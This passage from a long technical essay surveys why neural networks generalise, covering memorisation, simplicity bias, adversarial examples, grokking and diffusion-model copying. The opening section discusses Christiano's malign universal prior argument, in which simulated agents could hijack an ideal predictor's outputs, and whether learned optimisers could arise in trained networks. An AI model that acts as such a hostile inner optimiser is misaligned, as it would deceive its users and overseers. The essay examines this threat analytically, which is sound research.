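Cohen and Hutter accept that this hypothesis is coherent but deny that it would receive much weight. The inhabitants have to choose which world to imitate from some set of important and exploitable worlds. A program could sample from the same set directly, without first simulating a civilisation, and they argue that this program would be much simpler. Christiano suggests that the long address leaves room for a cleverer explanation, but they reply that the inhabitants have to pick the same location by chance, so the address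 takes as many bits as before. And if a broadcasting civilisation were the simplest explanation of the data, we should believe the same about our own lifetime of observations.

The disagreement depends on which of two programs is shorter, and nobody has calculated either length. The direct program must specify what makes a world important and exploitable, which could take many bits. The other program starts from very short laws of physics and simulates a civilisation that might work this out for itself, so it could be shorter. Cohen and Hutter are right that the burden of proof lies with the more elaborate story, but their argument doesn't show which program is shorter.

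Other researchers remain divided. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a move partway towards Christiano's view, from the earlier position that if correct reasoning took such simulators seriously, we should too, so there would be no attack to worry about. In the discussion of *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, participants agreed that the simulated agents would need a more efficient way to predict than the predictor that contains them. One thought such differences in efficiency were common, while another doubted that this one would exist. According to Cohen and Hutter, Christiano himself considers his argument only possibly correct for the systems people will actually build.

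### SGD doesn't search every program

Training a network by SGD is very different from ideal induction with the universal prior, which gives weight to every program at once. Suppose one program is 100 bits longer than another but saves one bit on each image. Under ideal induction, it starts with 2^100 times less weight, catches up after 100 images, and leads from then on. This is the crossing point n = K/s from the previous section. Ideal induction always reaches it, even if the two programs have nothing in common and no half-finished version of the longer one would work.

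SGD adjusts a single network using only local slopes. If no slope leads towards a short program that predicts the pictures perfectly, the program's shortness doesn't help SGD find it. The pseudorandom stream is an extreme example. Ideal induction would eventually find the generator and its seed, but a network trained on part of the stream would have no realistic chance of predicting the rest.

Ideal induction also considers far more candidates than gradient descent does. One comment on *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* describes a finite version that considers only programs below a chosen length and running time. Its extra prediction errors, measured in bits, are still guaranteed never to exceed the length of the best program within those limits. But with a maximum length of 1,000 bits, it must consider around 10^301 programs. A training run of a billion steps visits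 a billion settings of the weights, each a short distance from the last.

An ordinary image network also does a fixed amount of computation, far too little to simulate a universe and wait for life to evolve. Training favours some of the functions that fit the data over others. In *Better priors as a safety problem*, Christiano describes fitting a neural network as implicitly using the "wrong" prior, which makes networks need more data and generalise in ways people don't want.

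So the fact that an ideal reasoner could extract a lot from the CIFAR-10 images is no reason to expect SGD to do so, even with unlimited training. The possibility of hostile agents in the universal prior also doesn't show that they would appear in a trained network. A network might still become a learned optimiser, with its own search process, but SGD would have to build that process through small changes to the weights.

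## Why do networks that can memorise CIFAR-10 still generalise to new images?

Most functions that fit the training labels would fail on new images, but the networks SGD finds usually do well on them. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) showed how puzzling this is by training several image classifiers on CIFAR-10, then training the same designs again with every label replaced by a random one. The table gives their results for training with no penalty on large weights and no altered copies of the images.

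| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| Fully connected, one hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

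With the true labels, all four networks reached 100% training accuracy. Random labels have no relationship to the pictures, so a network can fit them only by memorising them. Zhang and colleagues got the networks to do this without adjusting the training settings, and training took only a small constant factor longer. When they randomised only some of the labels, the networks still fitted the whole training set, and test error rose steadily with the share of random labels. The networks were learning from the correct labels and memorising the random ones in the same training run.

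Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with one hidden layer can fit any labels on n examples using 2n + d parameters, where d is the number of input values. We can see why from a network of this form:

f(x) = Σ_j w_j max(a·x − b_j, 0)

We can choose the direction a so that every training image has a different value of a·x, and sort the images by that value. We then place the thresholds b_j so that the first image activates only the first neuron, the second image activates the first two, and so on. This lets us set w₁ to give the first image its label, w₂ to correct the second, and so on. For CIFAR-10, that takes 2 × 50,000 + 3,072 = 103,072 parameters. The construction works equally well for true and random labels, so we can't infer from a network's ability to fit the training set how well it will classify new images.

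This was a problem for classical learning theory, which bounds the gap between training and test error using a measure of how flexible a class of models is. One such measure, Rademacher complexity, is how well the best-fitting model in the class matches random +1 and −1 labels, on average. A class that can match every random labelling scores 1, the maximum, and the bound then doesn't rule out any test error.

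Standard remedies for overfitting didn't explain the results either. Penalising large weights and training on randomly cropped images raised Inception's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. Architecture mattered far more. Inception's test accuracy was 35 percentage points higher than the smallest fully connected network's, although both fitted the true training labels perfectly.

### Common patterns come first

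In *A Closer Look at Memorization in Deep Networks* (2017), Arpit, Jastrzębski and colleagues tested whether networks that can memorise everything also memorise real data and generalise by luck. They compared how networks train on real data and on noise.

One experiment trained a network for a single pass over the data from each of 100 random starting points. With real data, the network got many examples right almost every time and others wrong almost every time. When the data was noise instead, the examples differed much less in difficulty. Every example would be equally hard for a lookup table, so the easy examples suggest that the network was using patterns that many of them share.

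Another experiment used CIFAR-10 with 20% to 80% of the labels randomised. Accuracy on new, correctly labelled images peaked before the network had fitted most of its training set, then fell as it began to fit the random labels. Arpit and colleagues also measured the share of images so close to a decision boundary that an imperceptible change would alter the network's answer. That share grew during training and was higher for noise, which suggests that the networks learned simple functions before more complicated ones.

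*On the geometry of generalization and memorization in deep neural networks* (2021) notes that Arpit and colleagues didn't rigorously explain this order. It adds that more is known about deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add. These networks learn the strongest correlations between inputs and outputs first, so they memorise noise late. For ordinary networks, *Memorization in deep learning* (2024) attributes this order to gradients. Early in training, the gradients from mislabelled images point in inconsistent directions and largely cancel out, while those from images that share a pattern push the weights the same way.

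Once the network labels typical frogs correctly, most of the remaining gradient comes from unusual and mislabelled images, and SGD starts to fit those. But on some small arithmetic tasks, networks memorise first and learn the rule much later, which researchers call grokking.

### Some memorisation helps

Arpit and colleagues also found that dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, could slow the memorisation of random labels without lowering accuracy on real data. This seemed to suggest that memorisation is unnecessary, but Feldman and Zhang (2020) disagreed in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. They noted that even the networks trained with dropout memorised a significant fraction of the random labels and fitted the true labels almost perfectly.

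Feldman and Zhang defined the memorisation of a training example i precisely:

mem(i) = Pr[correct on i, after training with i] − Pr[correct on i, after training without i]

A typical picture of a bee scores near 0, because a network that had seen other bees would label it correctly without training on it. A mislabelled picture scores near 1, because nothing else in the dataset predicts its label. Measuring the score directly would require retraining the network many times for each example. Feldman and Zhang instead trained 4,000 networks on random subsets, each with 70% of the data, and compared the networks that had trained on a given example with those that hadn't.

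They used CIFAR-100, which is the same size as CIFAR-10 but has a hundred classes and only 500 training images in each. More than 18,000 of the 50,000 training images had memorisation scores above 0.25. They then found 1,015 pairs in which a memorised training image substantially improved accuracy on a particular test image. These pairs involved 888 test images, 774 of which depended on a single training image.

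Removing the training images in these pairs, at most 2% of the training set, lowered test accuracy from 76.06% to 73.52%. Almost all of the loss came from the 888 test images, where accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%.

Feldman and Zhang explain this generalisation by the long tail of rare subtypes in natural images. If a dataset has only one photograph of a bee from an odd angle, the network can't distinguish it from a mislabelled image. Memorising both kinds of image stores some useless labels, but it also helps the network classify test images that resemble the rare ones.

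Memorising a single training image can help a network classify new images that look very much like it. In the pairs of training and test images where Feldman and Zhang found the strongest effect, the two pictures were nearly always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs, which are artefacts of how the dataset was collected. Most pairs showed a weaker effect, and their pictures were usually of different but visually similar scenes. The benefit is probably smaller on CIFAR-10, which has ten times as many training images per class as CIFAR-100 and so fewer subtypes with only one example. Feldman and Zhang found just 35 pairs in MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits with little variety and thousands of examples per class.

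### Are simple functions more common among random networks?

None of this explains why the patterns a network learns usually also hold on new images. *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argues that the explanation starts before training. If we choose a network's weights at random, the resulting function is much more likely to be simple than a function chosen at random.

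They studied a case small enough to measure, in which the inputs were strings of seven binary digits. There were 128 possible inputs and 2^128 ways to assign a yes or no to every input. They set a network's weights at random 100 million times and recorded which functions it computed. They measured a function's complexity, K, by compressing its list of 128 answers. The probability of getting a particular function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

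There are about 2^K functions of complexity K, but a random network is less likely to compute any particular one as K grows, and the two effects nearly cancel. A random network is therefore about as likely to compute a simple function as a complex one, even though complex functions vastly outnumber simple ones.

Training data then tips the balance. Suppose the true rule has a complexity of 20 bits, and compare it with all the functions of 100 bits after training on 64 of the inputs:

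| | True rule, K = 20 | All functions with K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Number of functions | 1 | 2^100 |
| Number that fit 64 labels | 1 | about 2^36 |
| Relative probability of each | 2^(−20) | 2^(−100) |
| Total relative probability | 2^(−20) | 2^(−64) |

The true rule is 2^44 times more likely than all the 100-bit functions combined. If the bias were half as strong, with probability falling as 2^(−K/2), the ratio would drop to 16. This calculation is idealised, but it shows why a moderate preference for simplicity may not be enough.

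Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias towards simple functions in one type of network by starting it with larger random weights. After SGD had fitted 64 of the 128 inputs, the networks with the weaker bias did much worse on the rest when the true rule was simple. When the rule was very complex, both groups did poorly. A learner that picked at random from all the functions that fit the data did no better than chance. On CIFAR-10, fully connected networks trained on 5,000 images also generalised worse when they had larger initial weights or more layers, both of which weaken the bias.

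The small-scale experiment is strong evidence because the researchers changed the bias and observed the effect. The CIFAR-10 result is only consistent with the theory, since there are far too many possible functions to count. Mingard and colleagues also distinguish why large networks generalise at all from why some generalise better than others. They think this bias explains the first, while SGD may contribute to the second by helping networks learn useful features.

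### Would the networks generalise without SGD?

If most weight settings that fit the training data generalise well, even a terrible optimiser should find one that does. *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need* (Chiang, Ni and colleagues, 2023) tested this with a "guess-and-check" method, which generated random weights until a network labelled every training image correctly. When there were few training images, the method's test accuracy was comparable to SGD's.

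The experiments had to be tiny. According to the accompanying slides, *Loss landscape is all you need*, they used two classes at a time from MNIST or CIFAR-10, with between 2 and 32 training images. If a random network's answers were coin flips, only one network in 4.3 billion would fit 32 images. For the full CIFAR-10 training set, the equivalent figure is one in 10^50,000, so guess-and-check on that set is possible only in the thought experiment.

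Simple solutions should occupy more of the space of weights because they constrain fewer weights. Suppose a solution works only if each weight it constrains stays in an interval covering 1% of that weight's range, while the others can take any value. A simple solution that constrains 100 weights then fills 10^(−200) of the space, and a complex one that constrains 1,000 fills only 10^(−2000). A random search is far more likely to find the simple one.

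Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, turn this idea into a theorem for networks with continuous weights. They assume that a small network of width w and depth d could explain the data, and choose at random from all the settings of a larger network, of width W and depth D, that fit the n training examples. With high probability, and ignoring logarithmic factors and some constants, the chosen network's error rate on new examples is at most about:

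w × d × W × D / n

The larger network can contain the small one in a huge number of ways, because many of the extra weights can vary freely. Madhow and Wang prove a similar result when some training labels are wrong. Their proof adds narrow spikes to the small network, each of which changes the output for one mislabelled example to match its label and leaves the output for almost every other input unchanged.

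For an enormous network trained on CIFAR-10, however, the theorem guarantees nothing. Even with w = 10, d = 5, W = 1,000 and D = 10, the formula gives 500,000 / 50,000 = 10, and an error rate can never exceed 1 anyway. Making the network wider only increases the number. This doesn't prove that the network would do badly, but *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* proves that width harms random search in matrix factorisation, a simplified model of a neural network. In that model, random search generalises worse as width grows, and can do worse than gradient descent, but it generalises better as depth grows. So the small experiments by Chiang and colleagues may not show how random search would perform in a very wide network.

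The rival explanation is that SGD tends to find solutions that generalise, which *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (2022) calls implicit bias. The clearest example is a linear model, which predicts w·x for an input x. Each SGD step on squared error adds a multiple of a training example to w, so if w starts at zero, it remains a combination of the training examples. Any other w that fits the data equally well differs from this one by a vector at right angles to all the examples. Adding that vector leaves the training predictions unchanged but makes w longer. SGD therefore finds the shortest w that fits the data, even though the loss doesn't penalise length.

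For deep networks the preference is harder to describe, and it doesn't seem to depend much on the details of SGD. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* trained the same image network with 11 gradient methods and two gradient-free ones. Test accuracy varied somewhat, but all the trained networks generalised far better than a linear model.

The evidence best supports a combined explanation, in which the architecture makes simple functions common and the optimiser improves on that. SGD may become more important in wide networks. Mingard and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still have no consensus.

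These ideas also help explain double descent. Classical theory predicts that test error will fall as a model gets larger, then rise as it begins to fit noise. In neural networks, test error often falls again once the network is larger than it needs to be to fit the whole training set. Near the point where a network can only just fit the data, very few weight settings do so, and fitting every noisy label may require a complicated function. A much larger network can fit the same labels in many ways, so its bias towards simple functions has more solutions to select from. *Bow-tie architectures in biological and artificial neural networks* notes that error is still high at the start of this second phase and falls only after a dramatic increase in size. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) recounts that researchers had seen part of the pattern by 2015, when test error on MNIST and CIFAR-10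 kept falling as networks grew beyond the size needed for zero training error. So a gigantic network in the thought experiment could well be a better CIFAR-10 classifier than a small one.

### A simple classifier can still use the wrong clues

A network that does well on the test set may still fail on images from other sources. *A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* argues that a seemingly simple solution to a hard problem is probably a shortcut, meaning a superficial clue that works only in the setting where the data came from. Held-out test images come from the same setting, so they don't reveal the problem. A classifier that identifies ships by blue water may do well on CIFAR-10 and then fail on a ship in dry dock. The paper proposes using a small network to detect shortcuts, since anything such a network can learn easily is suspect. On this account, the bias towards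 simple solutions that helps networks generalise to new CIFAR-10 images can make them worse on images from elsewhere.

Some of the clues that networks use to classify images are invisible to people. The gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels shows how to alter an image so that a classifier gets it wrong, and the change needed is often too small for a person to notice. Researchers call the altered images adversarial examples. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, investigates their cause with an experiment described in the 2024 blog post *Ironing Out the Squiggles*. Suppose we alter pictures of birds until a classifier labels them as bicycles, alter pictures of bicycles until it labels them as birds, and then train a new network on these pictures with the classifier's labels. Every label looks wrong to a person, yet the new network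 does well on unaltered pictures of birds and bicycles.

The new network must have learned from the tiny alterations, so those patterns help to predict the class in normal images. Ilyas and colleagues call them non-robust features because a small change to the pixels can reverse them. Using them lowers the training loss, just as using wings does, and the loss does not favour the clues that people use.

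Non-robust features may not be the whole explanation. The same post describes an experiment by Justin Gilmer and colleagues in which a network learned to tell apart points on two concentric high-dimensional spheres, with radii of 1 and 1.3. After training on a million points, it made no errors on 10 million new ones. But its decision boundary was an ellipsoid that was wrong along most of its axes, so it would misclassify some points on each sphere. The correct rule was simpler and could be stated in one short sentence, but SGD found a rule that was right almost all the time and then had almost no error left to correct.

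Networks also lose accuracy on ordinary, unaltered photographs. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a new CIFAR-10 test set of about 2,000 images, closely following the original procedure. Accuracy dropped by 3 to 15 percentage points across a broad range of classifiers. They concluded that the new images were slightly harder and that the classifiers didn't generalise well even to this small change. Years of tuning against the old test set didn't appear to be the cause, because improvements on it came with even larger improvements on the new one.

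Adversarial training can make classifiers more robust. An algorithm searches for the most damaging small change to each image, and the network learns to give the right answer anyway. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* reports that Guy Gaziv and colleagues trained classifiers this way and then searched for larger changes that still fooled them. Many of those changes also altered what people thought they saw when shown the images for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size didn't. The post cites this as a sign that the problem may be solvable. One commenter replied that adversarial training treats only the symptoms, and another thought that the reliance on fine texture fades in larger models, so the question remains open. Adversarial training changes the loss and produces a better classifier of the same kinds of objects.

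### Does simplicity favour any other ability?

Mingard and colleagues define a function by the labels it gives. Two networks that label every possible picture identically therefore compute the same function, even if one also contains machinery for planning or proving theorems, so a bias towards simple functions can't favour the more capable network.

If we compare weight settings instead, the extra machinery is a disadvantage because it constrains more weights. With the 1% tolerance used earlier, constraining 1,000 more weights would shrink the volume by a factor of 10^2000. The gradient doesn't push the weights towards the extra machinery either. This holds exactly in the linear case, where weights that start at zero never move in a direction at right angles to every training example.

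Simplicity bias favours a simple classifier of CIFAR-10 images, and favours general-purpose mechanisms only if they make labelling those images simpler or more accurate.

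## When does a network memorise instead of learning the rule?

Nobody can write down the rule that a perfect CIFAR-10 classifier would follow, so it is hard to tell when a network has found it. Arithmetic is easier to study because we know the rule. Most experiments use modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. On a clock with five hours, numbered 0 to 4, three hours after 4 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 4 + 3 = 2.

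Here is the addition table for this clock, with 10 of the 25 answers missing:

| + | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | ? | 2 | ? | 4 |
| **1** | 1 | ? | 3 | 4 | ? |
| **2** | ? | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 |
| **3** | 3 | ? | 0 | 1 | ? |
| **4** | ? | 0 | 1 | ? | 3 |

Suppose a network trains on the 15 completed equations and researchers test it on the other ten. Each number is an arbitrary symbol to the network, with nothing to indicate that 3 comes after 2. The network could fit the training data perfectly either by storing the 15 answers separately, which wouldn't help with the other ten, or by finding the rule, which would let it solve those too.

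### A rule that arrives late

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022), in *Grokking*, trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to complete much larger tables. Their best-known example was division modulo 97, which has 9,312 possible equations. A network with about 400,000 parameters trained on half of the equations and got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. On the other half, it showed very little sign of improvement until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps in total to reach the same accuracy. They called this delayed improvement grokking.

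The delay between fitting the training equations and learning the rule depended heavily on the amount of data. In a task about combining rearrangements of five objects, the networks trained on between 25% and 30% of the equations. Within that range, removing one percentage point of the data raised the median time to learn the rule by 40% to 50%, so removing five points would make it five to eight times longer. The time needed to fit the training equations hardly changed. With much larger training sets, accuracy on the training and held-out equations rose almost together, so the long delays occurred when there was barely enough data to learn the rule.

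Power and colleagues describe this as a way to trade compute for data, but they left open whether it works on other kinds of dataset. It didn't always work even on their own. For the formula x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, the networks memorised the training equations but didn't generalise within 100,000 steps, even when trained on 95% of the table. The formula is short, so a rule that is easy to state can still be very hard for a network to learn.

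### What the network had learned

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues reverse-engineered a network to find out what changes inside it when it groks. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 equations. It soon got every training equation right, but generalised only after about 10,000 passes over the training set.

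The network had learned to place numbers on a circle and add their angles. For a clock with P hours, it gives the number a an angle of wa, where w = 2πk/P and k is a whole number called the frequency. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

It then gives each candidate answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)). A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, which happens when c is the correct answer. On the five-hour clock with k = 1, each hour is 72 degrees, and the scores for 4 + 3 are:

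| Candidate answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the correct angle | 144° | 72° | 0° | 72° | 144° |
| Score | −0.81 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.31 | −0.81 |

With 113 hours, this would barely separate neighbouring answers, because the correct answer would score 1 and the number next to it 0.998. The network separated them by adding the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five count equally, the correct answer scores 5 and the next number scores about −2.

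Nanda and colleagues confirmed this by deleting parts of the computation. Removing the five frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. They also used these deletions to track how the rule developed during training. The network first memorised the equations, then gradually built the circular method alongside the memorised answers. Test accuracy jumped only in a third phase, long after the circular method began to form, when weight decay (a penalty on large weights) removed the memorised answers.

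Networks use a version of the same method for multiplication. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that they turn multiplication into addition of exponents. Modulo 5, the powers of 2 are 1, 2, 4 and 3, with exponents 0, 1, 2 and 3. To multiply 4 by 3, we add their exponents, 2 and 3, to get 5. Exponents wrap round at 4, so 5 becomes 1. The answer is 2¹ = 2, which is the remainder when 12 is divided by 5.

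### Why the rule can replace memorised answers

If a network already gets every training equation right, why would further training change its method? Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, propose an answer based on two pressures. Cross-entropy still rewards larger logits, so it favours larger weights. Weight decay favours smaller ones. Training minimises the sum:

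total loss = cross-entropy + α × ½ × (sum of the squared weights)

α sets the strength of weight decay. Varma and colleagues use the word circuit for a mechanism inside the network that turns inputs into logits. A circuit is more efficient than another if it produces equally large logits with smaller weights. When a network contains both a memorising circuit and a circuit for the rule, training can lower the total loss by strengthening the more efficient one and weakening the other.

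Memorising becomes less efficient as the dataset grows, because the memorising circuit needs larger weights to store each new equation and stay equally confident. The circuit that computes the rule already gets new equations right, so it needs no change. Suppose the rule takes 1,000 units of squared weight, and memorising takes one unit per equation. Memorising 500 equations then takes less squared weight than the rule, and memorising 4,000 takes more. The point where the two are equal, here 1,000 equations, is the critical dataset size. The calculation resembles n = K/s for description length, with the size of the weights in place of bits.

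These numbers are only an illustration, but Varma and colleagues measured the same pattern in real networks. To isolate memorisation, they trained networks on random answers. As the dataset grew, these networks needed larger weights to produce the same logits, while networks that used the circular method for addition did not. Efficiency varied a lot between runs, and some memorising circuits were more efficient than some of the circuits for the rule.

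In a simplified simulation with two ready-made circuits, one for memorising and one for the rule, Varma and colleagues saw grokking only when the rule circuit was both more efficient and slower to learn. When they made it less efficient, it never took over. When they let both circuits develop at the same speed, test performance improved from the start, so efficiency alone doesn't produce a delay.

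The theory also predicted two effects that the researchers hadn't seen reported before. One is ungrokking. They trained a network on every equation until it had perfect accuracy, then continued training on a small subset of the same equations. Below a certain subset size, accuracy on the other equations fell to nearly zero. The rule still fit the subset, but memorising the subset had become more efficient. Changing the strength of weight decay barely changed the threshold, as the theory predicts, because the threshold depends on which circuit is more efficient, not on how strongly training favours efficiency.

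The other effect, semi-grokking, should occur near the critical size, where neither circuit has a clear advantage. Varma and colleagues trained 200 networks on between 1,500 and 2,050 equations, or 12% to 16% of the table. Long after fitting their training sets, at least six ended up generalising only partially, including one with 83% test accuracy. Others stayed at middling accuracy for millions of passes through the training set before learning the rule completely.

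The successful predictions are good evidence for the theory, but the theory relies on weight decay, and Power and colleagues saw grokking without it in a million-step run. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without weight decay or a similar penalty. This may be because their main runs were much shorter and computed each gradient from the whole training set, without the small-batch noise that Power and colleagues found helpful. Varma and colleagues suspect that gradient descent has its own, weaker tendency towards efficient circuits, similar to its tendency to find the shortest solution in a linear model.

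### Network size and the order of learning

The critical dataset size concerns which solution the network ends up with, while the order in which the solutions appear depends on how quickly the network can learn each one. Song and Ye measured these speeds on modular division. For each network size, they recorded how many passes over the data the network needed to learn the rule from half of the equations, and how many it needed to memorise random labels containing the same number of bits as the training answers.

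Larger networks memorised much faster. The number of passes was roughly:

memorisation time ≈ 12 × exp(11.1 × f)

f is the share of the network's storage capacity that the labels would fill. If they would fill half of it, memorisation takes about 3,100 passes. A network with ten times the capacity brings f down to 0.05 and takes about 21.

The time needed to learn the rule also fell as networks grew, but at first it fell less steeply than the time needed to memorise the equations. Small networks therefore learned the rule before they could memorise the equations, which helps explain why some with ample capacity showed no delay. A few learned it despite being slightly too small, by Song and Ye's estimate, to store all the answers. Above a certain size, networks memorised the equations faster than they learned the rule, and they started to grok.

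Song and Ye predicted this size from the point where the two times were equal. Across ten primes between 97 and 139, the predicted and actual sizes had a rank correlation of 0.988, although grokking typically began in networks about 32% smaller than predicted.

More data favours learning the rule over memorising. The number of equations grows roughly with the square of the prime, which makes memorisation slower. Song and Ye fitted curves to the ten primes and predicted that no network size would grok consistently for primes above about 168, with a 95% interval from 149 to 193. Some sizes still grokked consistently at 173, 181 and 191, but none of the sizes they tried did at 193, 197 or 199. At 199, 157 of the 190 runs learned the rule with no delay.

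As the network grows, memorisation time levels off at a few passes while the time to learn the rule keeps falling, so the curves cross a second time. For a prime of 113, the fitted constants give a grokking range from roughly 240,000 to 5 million parameters, and above that range the network would learn the rule first again. This is weak evidence because it is calculated from fitted curves, at a point where both times are only a few passes. But it suggests that extra capacity doesn't steadily make memorisation more likely to come first.

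### How many examples keep the rule learnable?

Varma and colleagues left open why the rule takes longer to learn. Tian's *Provable Scaling Laws of Feature Emergence from Learning Dynamics of Grokking* (2025) offers an explanation for networks with one hidden layer. At the start of training, the hidden layer computes random features, and the output layer memorises the answers by learning to fit them with those features. The hidden layer's gradients are mostly noise until the output layer has learned something about the answers. If the output layer fit the data perfectly, the hidden layer would receive no gradient, and weight decay helps by preventing this. In Tian's experiments with addition modulo 71, networks grokked with a small amount of weight decay but not without any.

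Once the hidden layer receives useful gradients, each of its neurons climbs towards a peak in a mathematical landscape determined by the training data. If the data includes every equation, the peaks for modular addition are the waves of the circular method. Tian proved that these peaks survive, with probability at least 1 − δ, when the network has only n randomly chosen equations and n is at least on the order of:

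M log(M/δ)

Here M is the number of hours on the clock, so there are M² equations altogether. Leaving out δ and the unspecified constant, the formula grows as follows:

| M | All equations, M² | M ln M | Share of the table |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | 529 | 72 | 14% |
| 113 | 12,769 | 534 | 4% |
| 1,000 | 1,000,000 | 6,908 | 0.7% |

The required share should shrink as the table gets larger, and Tian's experiments followed this trend. The last column doesn't predict the actual threshold, because the constant is missing. Learning the rule also saves more neurons as the table grows. For M = 113, memorising with one neuron per equation would take 12,769 neurons, while 224 are enough for the rule.

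With too little data, the landscape's peaks correspond to memorised equations instead of the rule. Near the boundary between too little data and enough, both kinds of peak can exist, and the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, can determine which kind the network reaches. Networks trained on 20% of the equations for addition modulo 127 learned the rule at learning rates of 0.001 and 0.002 but memorised the equations at 0.005.

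The choice of examples matters as well as their number. Tian proved that if every training equation has the same answer, such as all the pairs that add up to 3, the best solution in this landscape is to memorise pairs, however many there are. The proofs cover a simple type of network trained on squared error, and they describe what the hidden layer is drawn towards but don't guarantee the result of a full training run.

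### Image generators learn first and copy later

The image classifiers in the previous section learned common patterns early and memorised unusual examples later. The same order is much clearer in diffusion models, which many image generators use. Researchers train these models by adding random noise to pictures and having the network recover the originals. The trained model can then start from pure noise and remove it step by step to produce a new picture.

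A diffusion model with the lowest possible training loss would end up reproducing its training examples, because it moves noisy pictures towards them. Suppose each picture is a single pixel and the training set contains two pictures, −1 and +1. The noise has a standard deviation of 0.3, and the network has to estimate the original pixel from a noisy value of 0.4. The guess that minimises the average squared error on the training set is tanh(0.4/0.3²), or almost exactly 1, because +1 is much more likely to be the original. But if real pictures could take any value between −1 and +1 with equal probability, the best guess would be about 0.38.

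In practice, diffusion models produce plenty of new pictures. *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize* (Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues, 2025) found that a model begins to generate good new samples at one point in training and begins to memorise the training data only after a later point. The gap between the two grows with the size of the training set, so there is a long period in which researchers can stop training and have a model that generalises. Marion and Wu (2026), in *Understanding diffusion models requires rethinking (again) generalization*, summarise this result and tested it on CIFAR-10. They say that memorisation begins after a number of steps proportional to the number of training images.

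The researchers trained models on the first 2,048, 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 images in the dataset, and varied three other settings. They took memorisation to start when the loss on test images separated from the training loss. They also measured the share of generated images that closely matched a training image.

| Setting | Values tested | Start of memorisation | Best quality before memorisation |
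|---|---|---|---|
| Training images | 2,048 to 16,384 | Later, in proportion to the number of images | Better with more images |
| Parameters | 3 million to 201 million | Earlier in larger networks | Better in larger networks |
| Batch size | 16 to 128 | After fewer steps with larger batches, in proportion | Better with smaller batches |
| Learning rate | 0.00001 to 0.0004 | Later at higher rates, after adjusting for step size | Better at higher rates |

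Memorisation began after about the same number of passes over the data for each dataset size and batch size. The number of steps in one pass is the number of images divided by the batch size. With batches of 16, that is 128 steps for 2,048 images and 1,024 steps for 16,384. If the pattern continues to all 50,000 training images, memorisation would start after about 24 times as many steps as with 2,048.

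Larger networks memorised sooner but produced better pictures before they began memorising, so a simple ratio of capacity to data can't explain both effects. The standard measures of picture quality detected memorisation poorly. They compare the overall distribution of generated pictures with that of a set of real ones, and gave nearly the same result for the training and test images even when the model was copying. These experiments used one type of network on small subsets of one dataset, and Marion and Wu acknowledge that some findings may not hold at larger scales.

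They think large diffusion models rarely copy their training data largely because memorisation is slow and nobody trains them for long enough. The laboratory in the thought experiment has unlimited compute, so it could easily train for that long. A network with enough capacity would then gradually shift from generating new pictures of frogs to reproducing the ones it was trained on. A high learning rate might prevent this, because the minimum that copies the training set is typically very narrow, and gradient descent can't settle in a minimum that is too narrow for its step size.

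### Why the order differs

In grokking, a network memorises its training data before it learns the rule, whereas diffusion models learn general patterns first and memorise later. This is partly because different kinds of solution minimise the two training losses. For modular addition, with weight decay and enough equations, the rule gives a lower total loss than a lookup table, so longer training favours the rule. A diffusion model reaches its lowest training loss by copying its training data, so longer training favours copying.

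This explains where training ends up, but not what the network learns first. Varma and colleagues point out that arithmetic seems to have no useful solutions between memorising and knowing the rule. A circle with half its numbers in the wrong places gives mostly wrong answers, while each memorised equation lowers the loss immediately. Pictures, by contrast, have many useful partial patterns. A network that knows only that neighbouring pixels tend to match can already remove some noise from every image, and then improve gradually. Reproducing one particular picture of a frog requires details that help with very few other pictures.

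A diffusion model can grok if the task has an exact rule. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) trained one to do modular addition with images of numbers, and found both the delayed jump and the trigonometric method. In the main analysis, each number had only one image, so copying the right image exactly gave the correct output and didn't conflict with generalising. The order of memorising and generalising therefore depends on the task, not only on whether the network classifies or generates.

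Grokking can also occur on ordinary data, but researchers have to encourage it. *Omnigrok* (Liu, Michaud and Tegmark, 2022) reports it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, although the effect was weaker and the set-up unusual. Varma and colleagues explain that the networks started with very large weights, which let them memorise quickly but made them slow to learn the rule.

### Conditions that favour each outcome

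The table lists the conditions for a single task. They can have opposing effects, so a large network might memorise early and still learn the rule if it has enough data and weight decay.

| Condition | Outcome it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
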